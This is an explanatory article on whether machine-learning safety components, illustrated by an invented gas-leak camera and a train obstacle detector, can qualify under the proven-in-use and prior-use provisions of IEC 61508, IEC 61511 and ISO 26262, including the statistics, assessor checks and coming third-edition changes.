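# Proven-in-use and prior-use arguments for machine-learning components

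## What does it mean to call a safety component proven in use?

Roughly, a component is "proven in use" when its record in real service gives good grounds for believing that it has few enough dangerous design faults for the job, even if its makers never followed a safety standard's development rules. The term comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people rely on to act correctly when something goes wrong. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, uses the term. Chemical plants and refineries follow the related standard IEC 61511, which uses the corresponding term "prior use", and railways have their own provisions.

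These rules took shape around transmitters, controllers and hand-written programs. Engineers now also want to use neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data, in safety equipment. Whether a good service record can qualify such a component is an open question.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is a protective job, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, or braking a train that has passed a stop signal. Marvin Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides the equipment for it into detectors, a logic solver (often one or more computers) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. Each occasion on which the function has to act is called a demand. If a gas detector misses a leak, that is a dangerous failure. If it shuts the plant down when there is no leak, engineers count that as a safe failure, even though the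 shutdown costs money.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Analysts estimate the risk without the function, compare it with the risk they can tolerate, and pick the level that closes the gap. Each level has two numerical bands, which Rausand gives as follows:

| SIL | Probability of failure on a demand (low-demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous mode) |
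|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low-demand mode means that demands come no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as the proof test (the periodic check for hidden faults). A low-demand SIL 2 function may fail on up to one demand in 100. The hourly band applies to functions with more frequent demands. Its upper limit is one dangerous failure in about 11 years of continuous running for SIL 1, and one in about 11,000 years for SIL 4.

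Strictly, a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function. By a "SIL 2 camera", engineers mean a camera good enough to serve in a SIL 2 function.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware wears out as seals harden and contacts corrode, and two identical units will fail at different times. Engineers call these random hardware failures and estimate their rate statistically by running enough units for long enough.

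Software fails because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in its specification, design or code, and not because it wears out. Every copy has the same fault, which causes a failure whenever the triggering condition occurs. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, had a fault that took effect only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that operators needed some practice before they could type that fast, so the danger grew as they gained experience.

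*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the safety integrity level (SIL) to guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. People thought at the time that nobody could assign a probability to systematic failures, especially those in software, so a graded level served as a substitute. The level became both a target for the safety function and a label for a set of development methods. Because of this second role, the standards normally deal with systematic faults by controlling the development process. Developers write a detailed specification, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, review that code, and test until they have exercised a required share of its statements and branches (structural coverage), using stricter methods for higher SILs.

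Bishop finds no technical basis for assuming that this route delivers the failure rates in the table. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a Gresham College lecture, Martyn Thomas (2017) calls the correlation between development methods and failure rates weak at best, except for software mathematically proved free of the relevant faults.

Bishop also describes a team that built a 200,000-line program using a process that complied with SIL 1. From the pattern of faults found during development, he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at release, which gave a worst-case average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. The hourly band for SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was probably pessimistic. But even a figure of 14,000 hours, which rests on an assumption Bishop calls unjustified,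 would miss the band. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a compliant development process, the usual alternative to relying on a service record, doesn't guarantee the required failure rate.

### Credit from operating history

The alternative is to look at how the component has performed in use. This is most obviously useful to owners of existing plants, who may have instruments that have worked for years but were never assessed against IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) also lists users who want to replace old equipment and designers of new plants who can't find an assessed device to buy. Schäbe and Braband add the case of products certified under another standard, or for a lower integrity level than the new application needs.

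Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome point out in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* that using mass-market commercial software cuts development costs and is sometimes the only practicable way to build a system. They also see a safety argument for it, because a large body of users will report faults and the developers can then fix them. They expect high reliability from a small, well-made program with wide use, good fault reporting and a stable design. Stability matters because a release with new functions brings new faults that earlier use could not have revealed.

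Thomas argues that a service record can provide evidence about systematic faults because a program's inputs arrive at random, even if the program contains nothing random. Some engineers instead conclude that it makes no sense to speak of software failing with a probability, because a program in the same state with the same inputs does the same thing every time.

Schäbe and Braband model service as a random walk through all the input sequences the component could receive, a few of which lead to a wrong output. If the walk rarely reaches those few, different faults act independently, the mix of inputs stays steady, and the system restarts after each failure and carries on, then the failures form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random times but at a constant average rate. A long period without failures is evidence against a high rate, because such a period would be unlikely if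 the rate were high.

That rate depends on both the component and its surroundings. Engineers use the term operational profile for the set of conditions and inputs that a component meets, with the frequency of each. If the profile changes, the old record may be of little use in predicting how often the component will fail. A well-known example is the European rocket Ariane 5. Its builders reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, including the software, and reduced testing because of the unit's record. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and a data conversion failed. This crashed both the main computer and the back-up, which ran the same software.

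The record also has to be long enough. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 machines had built up about 50,000 flawless hours before the first overdose. That figure is generous, as it seems to count each treatment as an hour. A SIL 1 claim under IEC 61508 would have needed 300,000 hours.

The record must also be of the same component. Schäbe and Braband would usually treat a version with a bug fixed as a different one. Someone must also notice the failures and record them, along with the hours of use. The 61508 Association expects a user to have, among other things, a formal data system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a log of firmware revisions, and evidence that the old and new applications are comparable. It calls the requirements "very demanding". Thomas thinks most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical applications can't show that future inputs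 will resemble past ones, that users caught every dangerous failure, or that the software stayed unchanged. He also thinks customers and regulators accept such arguments far too often.

### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a software element whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of programming by hand. The typical example is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers can make one that recognises leaking gas without writing down what a leak looks like. They collect pictures with and without leaks, label them, and run a training program that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

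Learned components still have systematic faults. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), describe an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Every copy of that classifier would be liable to mistake a dog in the snow for a bear.

Whether a model's weights change after release matters a great deal for any service record. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, so a unit computes the same function in its tenth year as on its first day. Developers may instead retrain the model on new data and issue the new weights as an update, in which case the model changes only with each release. A model that learns in service adjusts its own weights as it runs, so two units that were identical when they left the factory can end up with different weights. The National Academies consider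 retraining necessary for many systems that work in the open world, because these systems will keep encountering things that were absent from their training data.

The usual development rules fit learned components badly. The specification of a learned component is, in effect, its set of training examples, and the National Academies note that such a specification is always incomplete. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe the consequences for traceability: engineers struggle to find the root cause of a wrong output, and because they can't confine the effects of retraining to one part of the model, they have to validate the whole system again afterwards. A code reviewer can check the arithmetic but learns almost nothing about whether the network can detect a leak. Structural coverage is no more informative, because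 much the same arithmetic runs for any image, and a single test image may exercise nearly every line of code.

A route that starts from results is understandably appealing. Morikawa and Matsubara compare five ways to bring learned components toward the standards, and they credit only proven in use with assuring both the development process and the output. But a component would have to meet the route's conditions to get that assurance, and meeting them is difficult. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, report that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, suggests adapting proven in use to AI. They think its direct adoption "remains an open question". Their own design forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship, and they left the emergency shutdown to a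 separate conventional system.

The National Academies explain that training tends to favor accuracy in common situations over accuracy in rare ones. This is one reason for caution about proven-in-use arguments for machine-learning components, because a service record also samples rare situations least.

### A gas camera and a train

Two invented products illustrate the problem. The first is a camera that watches pipework in process plants, uses a neural network to recognise escaping gas, and triggers a shutdown when it detects a leak. Plants have 2,000 of these cameras in service, and each is exposed to a real leak about once in ten years. This is low-demand mode, so the target is a probability of missing a leak. The relevant exposure is the number of leaks, about 200 a year across the fleet, not the millions of hours the cameras spend watching sound pipes.

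An obstacle detector might run on 500 driverless trains, each operating 6,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours for the fleet. Its neural network checks the line ahead for people, vehicles and fallen trees, and applies the brakes when it detects one. We assume that each train needs to brake for an obstacle well over once a year, so the hourly band applies. Failing to brake for a person on the track is a dangerous failure, while braking for a shadow is a safe one.

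The train has real counterparts. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They concluded, from the performance data they had, that non-redundant sensing components that rely on machine learning alone can't reach the hazard rates for SIL 3. They propose two independent channels, preferably one of them without AI, and a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The invented trains have a single channel to keep the arithmetic simple. All 500 start with the same frozen weights, and the 2,000 cameras also share one frozen model.

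## What does the general standard IEC 61508 require, and does it let learned software qualify?

IEC published the second and current edition of IEC 61508 in 2010. It defines proven in use as a demonstration that dangerous systematic faults in an element are unlikely enough for every safety function using the element to reach its required SIL. An element can be a whole device or a piece of software inside one. The demonstration must rest on an analysis of operating experience with a specific configuration of the element, so the claim covers only one version with one set of settings. Each safety function has its own required SIL, so a record good enough for a SIL 1 function may not be enough for a SIL 2 function.

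The definition of proven in use covers only systematic faults, which Route 2S addresses. Route 2S is easy to confuse with Route 2H. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists "Route 2H" among concepts similar to proven in use, but the H stands for hardware, and that route uses field data to estimate random failures.

### Routes for software that already exists

Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, gives a supplier three ways to justify reusing a program. Under Route 1S, the developers followed IEC 61508 from the start, at the right SIL. Under Route 2S, the supplier argues that the software is proven in use. Under Route 3S, an assessor reviews a development process that did not comply and looks for enough evidence to accept the software anyway. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a set of checklists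 for developers and certifiers, explains that Route 2S treats the software as though it were hardware, under clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. The checklists are guidance and not part of the standard, but they list what an assessor is likely to want to see.

In 2016 IEC added a ten-page supplement on software reuse, IEC TS 61508-3-1. IEC (2016) explains in the introduction that engineers often fit an existing program into an application that "might be slightly different" from the original one, rather than write new software. According to Standards Australia's *IEC TS 61508-3-1:2016* (2016), the supplement covers proven-in-use claims for functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2.

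### What an assessor checks

The supplier must define the software element and keep it under configuration management, meaning a controlled record of every version and its parts, for the whole period the claim covers. If no single version has enough operating hours, the supplier may pool several releases, but only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one.

Hours of use must come from traceable copies. The 61508 Association accepts actual licence sales or downloads, but not licences sold in untraceable blocks, because nobody can show that those copies were ever run. The supplier also needs a defensible assumption about how much of the time each copy is running.

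The supplier also needs a database of the faults that its staff and customers have found, and has to estimate the true fault rate, since customers don't report everything. Together, the sales and fault records must show that fault density, roughly the number of faults relative to the amount of software in use, is falling overall. The new application's operational profile must also be similar to the old one's. Finally, the supplier uses this evidence to calculate a failure figure, compares it with the band for the intended SIL, and states how much confidence the record supports.

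Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* lists conditions beyond the numerical ones, with clause numbers that match the standard's first edition. An assessor should weigh the evidence against the element's complexity, its share of the risk reduction, the consequences of a failure and the novelty of the design. The new application may use only the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements. For example, if a controller's basic shutdown logic has been in service for ten years, that record doesn't count as evidence for a communications feature that few users have switched on.

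### What the route cannot replace

A good record does not remove the need for the hazard analysis, the choice of SIL, the validation of the finished safety function or the safety manual. The manual is for the integrator, the company that builds the element into a safety function. The 61508 Association expects it to cover the element's exact configuration, the hardware the element runs on, outstanding problems, the assumptions behind safe use, the handling of faults, and the rules the integrator has to follow. Someone must also be able to justify every claim in the manual. For the gas camera, the outstanding problems would include the kinds of leak the network is known to miss.

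A supplier can combine the routes. In one case the checklists describe, an old release with a long record is accepted under Route 2S and becomes the baseline. The supplier then justifies the changes made since that release under Route 3S and develops everything afterwards in full compliance under Route 1S. This plan is sensible for a hand-written program that has had a few dozen small fixes. It works badly for a neural network, because Route 3S requires a design specification precise enough to show compliance, as well as reviews and tests of all parts of the code. Retraining a network doesn't produce a list of small changes to review, so the combined route fails at the first retraining unless developers find some other way to examine the network.

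### The automotive version

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Clause 14 of its Part 8 sets out a proven-in-use argument on the same idea, with numerical limits in the clause itself. The manufacturer counts "observable incidents". These are failures that come to its notice, that the component caused, and that could have violated a safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking. The limits, and the service needed to support them at 70% confidence if no incident occurs, are as follows:

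| ASIL | Limit on observable incidents per hour | Incident-free service needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million hours |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million hours |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million hours |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion hours |

A large car maker can reach such totals. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year build up 400 million hours, so three years without an incident would satisfy the ASIL D line. The 500 driverless trains, at 3 million hours a year, would need 400 years. (Trains don't come under ISO 26262, so this is only for scale.)

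The limits may be this strict because a component is only part of a safety function. Analog Devices makes this point about a figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a SIL 2 component, which is the bottom of the SIL 2 band. The intent may have been to give each component a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole function.

The target is less open to dispute in the automotive clause than in IEC 61508, but the incident count is just as open to dispute because it omits unreported incidents.

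### A neural network against the wording

None of these conditions depends on how the developers produced the program, so the route looks promising for learned components. Some of the conditions even suit a neural network. The gas camera's weights are stored in a file, and comparing checksums will show whether two cameras have the same weights. The maker knows how many cameras it has sold and can log when they are running.

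Other conditions are harder to apply. Clause 7.4.10 accepts an element only if its function is clearly restricted and specified. The camera's function is restricted, since it either raises an alarm or doesn't. But a set of training images doesn't specify it clearly, so the maker would have to write down which gases, leak sizes, distances and weather the claim covers, and then show that the record contains enough leaks of each kind. Similar use is also harder to establish for a camera than for a pressure transmitter, because the comparison has to cover everything that might appear in front of the lens, rather than just a range of pressures, temperatures and fluids.

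Fault density is harder to apply to a neural network. In a hand-written program, a fault is a mistake at an identifiable place, so two users who report the same mistake have found one fault. If the cameras miss three leaks in fog and one in low sun, someone has to decide whether the network has four faults, two or one, because the answer can't be found in the weights. The share of leaks missed avoids this difficulty and is probably the better figure to present. The demand for falling fault density is also awkward, because density normally falls when developers repair what users report, but a frozen model never improves and retraining produces a different model.

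Complexity and novelty also make it harder for a neural network to qualify. An assessor has good reason to want more evidence for a new kind of image recogniser than for a simple controller with the same operating hours, but the conditions don't specify how much more.

The 2010 edition does not seem to forbid learned software outright. Morikawa and Matsubara cite a table in Part 3 in which IEC does not recommend AI for fault correction. They attribute this to dynamic reconfiguration, meaning that a system changes itself as it runs, which a gas detector with a frozen model does not do. They also believe that the functional safety standards rule out any design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements, which would exclude every neural network. But a proven-in-use argument ends in a failure probability for software, so the standard already allows such figures, at least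 for finished products with an operating record.

### The case for accepting it

Morikawa and Matsubara include proven in use among their five concepts and argue briefly that it should be acceptable for learned components because many safety standards already accept it. The software binary and the microprocessor must be identical to those in the recorded use, and the record must be long, for example a year or more under IEC 61508.

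The condition on the processor is reasonable because the same weights can give slightly different results on a chip that rounds its arithmetic differently. The condition on time is weak by itself because a single gas camera will probably run for a year without encountering a leak.

To compare the concepts, they give each a score from 0 to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty, and work after retraining, where a lower total is better. The alternatives are:

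- a conventional monitor that watches the learned component and takes over its safety requirements (total 7);
- three or more diverse learned components working independently (total 11);
- an assessment of the development process, helped by tools that explain a model's outputs (total 7);
- a measurement of how often the component's output is dangerously wrong (total 5).

Proven in use also scores 5. It needs no extra hardware and little work beyond collecting data, but it gets the worst possible mark for work after retraining, with the comment that relearning "is not allowed". They warn that the strict conditions can stop a product from improving quickly, and they prefer assessing the process and measuring dangerous outputs.

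The scores are rough judgements of cost and difficulty, and don't measure how convincing the resulting evidence would be. The paper also does not work through an example of a learned component being accepted on its record. So the proposal makes a fair case that the concept can apply to learned components, but gives much less reason to think that one would pass.

Their preferred measurement has a related problem. They take it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors, and require

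P > 1 − L/D

where P is the probability that an output falls within the safe range, L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3 they arrive at a permitted error probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures and four demands an hour. Few developers can test a component often enough to observe errors that rare. In the paper's example, a network measures distance and its errors follow a normal distribution, so that a modest number of measurements fixes the whole curve, including its far ends. A network's worst errors tend to come from unusual scenes, and nothing guarantees that they follow the curve fitted to ordinary ones. Long service at least exposes the component to some real unusual scenes.

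### Experts dispute the statistics too

Ladkin writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle "black box" software whose inner workings engineers can't analyse, and trained networks are usually of that kind. Statistical techniques could in theory fill the gap, but he calls their use on safety-related software controversial. His account gives a reason to doubt that proven in use is settled, though Morikawa and Matsubara treat it as a settled idea that learned components could borrow.

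That is a passing remark in a paper about something else, but Ladkin has been directly involved in the dispute. He had a large part in rewriting Annex D of Part 7, which covers judging existing software by its operational history, for the standard's next edition. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2022) was content with the rewrite but reported near-universal agreement that the annex is not enough. The specialists could not agree on what to add. A German committee that he had proposed and chaired in 2016 fell apart, and two colleagues were considering a separate, more detailed IEC document.

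A supplier of a learned component faces the same dispute as a supplier of ordinary software over how much a failure-free record proves, and must also deal with the problems of specification and similar use.

### Sorting AI by what engineers can show

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, takes a more cautious approach. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. A technical report contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession sees its own practice.

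The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how fully engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. The standard's third edition uses these classes. BSI, the British standards body, gives the draft scope of Part 1 on its public comment page, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

| Class | What engineers can do | TR 5469 (2024) | Draft scope of Part 1, third edition |
|---|---|---|---|
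| I | Develop and review the technology under existing safety standards | Apply those standards | Included |
| II | Do so only partly, but identify extra methods that close the gap | Apply them with additional requirements | Included, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Find no known methods that close the gap | No known way to reduce the risk enough | Only a note that SILs can apply to the hardware running it |

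One product can contain components of more than one class. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to be class II or III, depending on what its developers can demonstrate. The same type of network might be class II for a narrow task and class III for an open-ended one.

The report also grades how the AI is used, from level A1, where it can make decisions automatically within a safety system, down to level D, where engineers have isolated it so that it cannot affect the safety function. Both the gas camera and the train's obstacle detector are level A1. At every level except D, the classification allows learning only during development. A camera that kept adjusting its weights in service would fall outside the scheme, and it would have no "specific configuration" for a service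 record to cover.

Ladkin objects to the report's description of an AI system as a model that holds the knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. Under that description, engineers can check the algorithm by existing methods. He contrasts this with the flight control of NASA's NF-15B research aircraft, in which a neural network adjusted the control commands and kept learning during flight. In such an adaptive controller, the learned part belongs to the controller, which issues commands to the actuators, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report doesn't adequately address adaptive control.

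His objection seems right for flight controllers but matters less for the camera and the train. In both, a network judges an image and ordinary code then triggers a shutdown or applies the brakes, which is close to the arrangement the report describes. Ladkin's own proposal also allows for field evidence. A model that uses vague concepts, such as whether a medical scan looks normal, can still be accurate, and he says that experience and agreement with expert judgement determine its accuracy.

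### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, as the 61508 Association does not expect the third edition until early 2027 (*Standards Development*). National committees have been working through drafts of the third edition since 2022. The vote on the draft of Part 3 ran from 21 February to 16 May 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The final text of that part was registered on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS. The final vote on Part 7, which contains Annex D, closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* still listed the part as in development after the vote.

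The change summary for Part 7 lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D, but no new method of calculation. The larger change for software may be in Part 3. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, IEC has moved the requirements of the 2016 supplement into the main text and extended them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability is a grade from 1 to 4 for an element's protection against systematic faults. The supplement's claims stopped at SIL 2, so the new edition will add requirements for reused software at the levels where evidence is hardest to get. The summary doesn't indicate how much operating history could contribute at those levels.

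The same summary mentions guidance on "data driven systems". This appears to mean systems configured by application data, which have their own annex in the draft's contents list. An example is a standard controller that an engineer sets up for one particular plant. The term could easily be mistaken for a reference to machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to examples.

On AI, Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* confirms that the final text of Part 1 clarifies the scope through "software technology class", the drafts' term for the classes of TR 5469. The table above bases its treatment of each class on the 2025 draft, and the published text could differ. The drafts were also inconsistent with each other. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* gives a scope for Part 3 that applies to class I and then names classes II and III without saying whether they are included.

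For class II, much depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. In its proposal for the specification, BSI says that the existing general standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used in development. These requirements are to be read alongside the existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, from the Serbian standards body ISS.

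*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) describes the group's direction shortly before a meeting in Sydney. Kindermann heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is one of the colleagues who had considered a document on statistical evaluation. He wanted AI developers to adopt requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid, instead of putting data into a system and being satisfied when it behaves well. He thought that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but that people might one day have to explain why they had not used it.

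A maker of gas cameras who wants to use operating history as evidence today has to argue from the conditions in the 2010 edition. If the published scope matches the draft, the third edition will also require the maker to show that the network belongs in class II and to meet TS 22440, even with a clean service record.

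## Could a learned device enter a process plant on prior use?

Under IEC 61508, the supplier normally makes the case that a component is proven in use. IEC 61511 also lets a plant's owner accept a device because it has worked well for that owner. The gas camera could become a candidate for such acceptance after some years on site, even if its maker had never attempted a claim under IEC 61508.

The rules are in clause 11.5 of IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first and main part of IEC 61511. The amended version, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), keeps all the clause's headings. A companion report, IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), describes the standard as recognised good practice in many countries and a regulatory requirement in a growing number of them.

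### The owner makes the claim

IEC defines prior use as a user's documented assessment, based on earlier operation in similar environments, that a device is suitable for a safety instrumented system (the process industry's name for the equipment that carries out safety functions). Proven in use starts from the manufacturer's design basis, such as the temperature, vibration and corrosion limits the designers worked to. Prior use concerns how the device has performed once installed, often in conditions that differ from that design basis.

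Manufacturers who want to claim that their own devices are suitable for safety systems have to use IEC 61508, because IEC 61511 does not apply to such claims. So the camera's maker can supply records to an owner but can't make the prior-use claim itself. This exclusion dates from the first edition of IEC 61511 (2003), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints.

Under the standard, safety planning and national regulations determine who carries out each requirement. The 61508 Association says an owner may delegate the assessment to a supplier or system integrator but keeps overall responsibility. This is uncomfortable with a learned component, because the owner is responsible for a network whose training data it has probably never seen.

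Tying the claim to one owner's sites suits a camera in one respect. A network's mistakes depend heavily on what is in the picture, and five years of records from one refinery cover that refinery's steam, floodlights and pipe racks. But a single owner has few leaks to learn from. An owner with 20 cameras, each exposed to a leak about once in ten years, can expect about ten leaks in five years. Cameras that miss one leak in 20 have a 60% chance of catching all ten, although their miss rate is five times the SIL 2 limit. The owner could borrow records from other companies, but would then have to show that their sites are similar.

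### Evidence that every device needs

Clause 11.5.2 requires a device to comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 or satisfy the clauses on prior use, and an owner may combine the two. The device must also suit the place where it will work. IEC gives the example of a valve, whose failure rate can depend on whether the plant moves it often or leaves it still for long periods.

Clause 11.5.3 applies to every device that an owner accepts on prior use. It requires "evidence of suitability", mainly to show that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough for the required SIL. This evidence must cover the manufacturer, the identity of the device, its performance in similar operating environments, and the volume of experience.

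The owner has to consider the manufacturer's quality system and configuration management. For a pressure transmitter, the owner asks whether the manufacturer builds every unit alike and can identify the firmware installed in each one. For the camera, the owner should ask the same about the training images, their labels, the training program and the resulting weights. A manufacturer could control its firmware tightly and still be unable to reconstruct the data set used to train a particular release.

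The device also needs an adequate specification and a specified revision number, and the owner must keep it under a management-of-change procedure. If the maker changes the device, the owner must evaluate how significant the change is and justify any continued reliance on the old evidence. New weights count as a change, even when the casing, lens and circuit boards stay the same.

"Operating environment" covers any condition of the installation that could affect how the device functions. IEC's examples include the outdoor environment, extremes of process temperature and pressure, solids or corrosives in the process fluid, maintenance arrangements and power supply quality. The general wording also covers conditions that affect a camera, such as glare and drifting steam, but an owner who checks only the listed examples will probably miss these.

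The owner may count experience from outside safety systems, because a field device such as a sensor or valve usually behaves the same way wherever it is installed. Cameras that only alert operators could therefore build up a record before anyone connects them to a shutdown system.

IEC does not specify how many hours or demands of experience a device needs. Owners mainly record their experience in a list of approved equipment. They should add a device only after enough successful operation, review the list regularly, and remove anything that performs badly. IEC recommends experience with a sufficient number of units in more than one installation, over a period long enough to reveal early failures such as those caused by poor specification or installation. It notes that credible failure statistics typically require much more experience than prior use does. Route 2S in IEC 61508 is stricter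 on this point because it requires a calculated failure figure.

A note to IEC's definition of a random hardware failure helps explain this leniency. IEC prefers a qualitative approach to systematic failures because their reliability is very difficult to estimate from field data. The likelihood of a systematic failure depends on the probability that the fault exists and how often the condition that triggers it arises. The probability that the fault exists is uncertain and hopefully small for most instruments, but it is close to 1 for a neural network, since any image recogniser will get some pictures wrong. The network's failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often difficult pictures occur, and a general record of satisfactory service is weak evidence about that.

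The 61508 Association is more demanding than the clause about record-keeping. Besides the failure data, firmware log and evidence of comparable applications already described, its checklist includes:

- recorded hours in use;
- a means of judging the device's safety integrity, and its suitability for the intended use, from the recorded data;
- evidence of the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration systems;
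- proof that someone updates and reviews the records regularly.

The camera's owner should log every known leak as well as the hours.

### Three kinds of programmable device

Clauses 11.5.4 to 11.5.6 add requirements for devices that contain software. They sort these devices by the kind of programming open to the user.

| Kind of device | What the user can change | Typical example | Highest SIL on prior use |
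|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program language | A few preset parameters | Smart pressure transmitter | SIL 3 |
| Limited variability language | Logic built from ready-made functions | Ordinary programmable controller | SIL 2 |
| Full variability language | Anything a programmer can write, for example in C or Java | General-purpose computer | None (IEC 61508 applies) |

The names are slightly misleading because they describe what the user can change on the device, not how the manufacturer wrote its firmware. A smart transmitter's firmware is usually written in a language such as C, but the transmitter still counts as a fixed-program device because the user can only adjust its range and a few other settings.

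At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the owner of a fixed-program device must identify every setting that could affect safety, confirm that any defaults left in place are appropriate, and show that unused features are unlikely to interfere with the safety function. The evidence must also match the planned installation's input and output signals, modes of use, functions and configurations.

SIL 3 also requires an assessment that shows three things. The first is that the device can do the job and that prior use has shown a low enough probability of dangerous failure, whether from random hardware failures or from systematic faults in the hardware or software. The second is that appropriate hardware and software standards were applied. The third is that the device has been used or tested in configurations representative of the intended operational profiles.

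Programmable controllers have to meet all the requirements for fixed-program devices at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and additional ones. The owner has to identify any difference between the old and new operating environments and show, by analysis or testing, that systematic faults remain unlikely in the new one. The amount of experience required depends on the SIL and the device's complexity. An ordinary industrial controller configured for safety work also needs embedded software with a good history in safety applications, and protection against unauthorised changes.

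A logic solver for a SIL 2 function needs a formal assessment as well. IEC requires all the measures on a list that includes program sequence monitoring, plausibility checks on values, documented tests with deliberately inserted faults, and a condition that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration".

Owners who program a device in a full variability language can't rely on prior use at any SIL. Clause 11.5.6 requires them to follow Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 instead, under which Route 2S might still be available.

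### Is the gas camera a fixed-program device?

The definitions favour this reading. IEC describes a sensor as the part of a system that measures or detects the process condition, and its examples include process switches, which give a yes-or-no output much like the camera's. Its definition of software covers data as well as programs, so the weights count as software. Because the maker supplies them and the user can't modify them, they are embedded software, like a transmitter's firmware. If the user can set only a sensitivity, an alarm delay and perhaps the area to watch, the device has a "few pre-defined" parameters, and frozen weights ensure that nothing else changes.

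The opposing argument is that the clause treats such devices leniently because it assumes they are simple, with a few settings that mostly explain their behaviour, and that its writers did not have image recognisers in mind. An engineer can predict what a pressure transmitter will do from its range, damping and fault settings, and can check the prediction with a pump and a gauge. The camera's sensitivity setting reveals very little about whether the camera will spot a small leak against a bright sky. The owner has to consider every setting that could affect safety, yet the weights have the most influence, and the owner can neither adjust nor interpret them.

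An assessor might also cite IEC 61511's exclusion of AI from SIL 2 logic solvers. The standard does not define artificial intelligence, but it pairs AI with dynamic reconfiguration, which suggests that the committee was worried about systems that alter themselves. Morikawa and Matsubara explain IEC 61508's advice against AI for fault correction in the same way. Even so, the wording excludes all AI, including frozen models.

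The exclusion does not apply to the sealed camera, however, because IEC states that sensors are not part of the logic solver. The owner could instead send pictures from 20 plain video cameras to one central computer running the same network with the same weights. That computer would probably count as the logic solver, and the exclusion would then apply at SIL 2. If the plant's engineers had programmed the computer in C++, prior use would not be available at all. The wording has the odd result that identical weights could qualify in the camera but not in the central computer.

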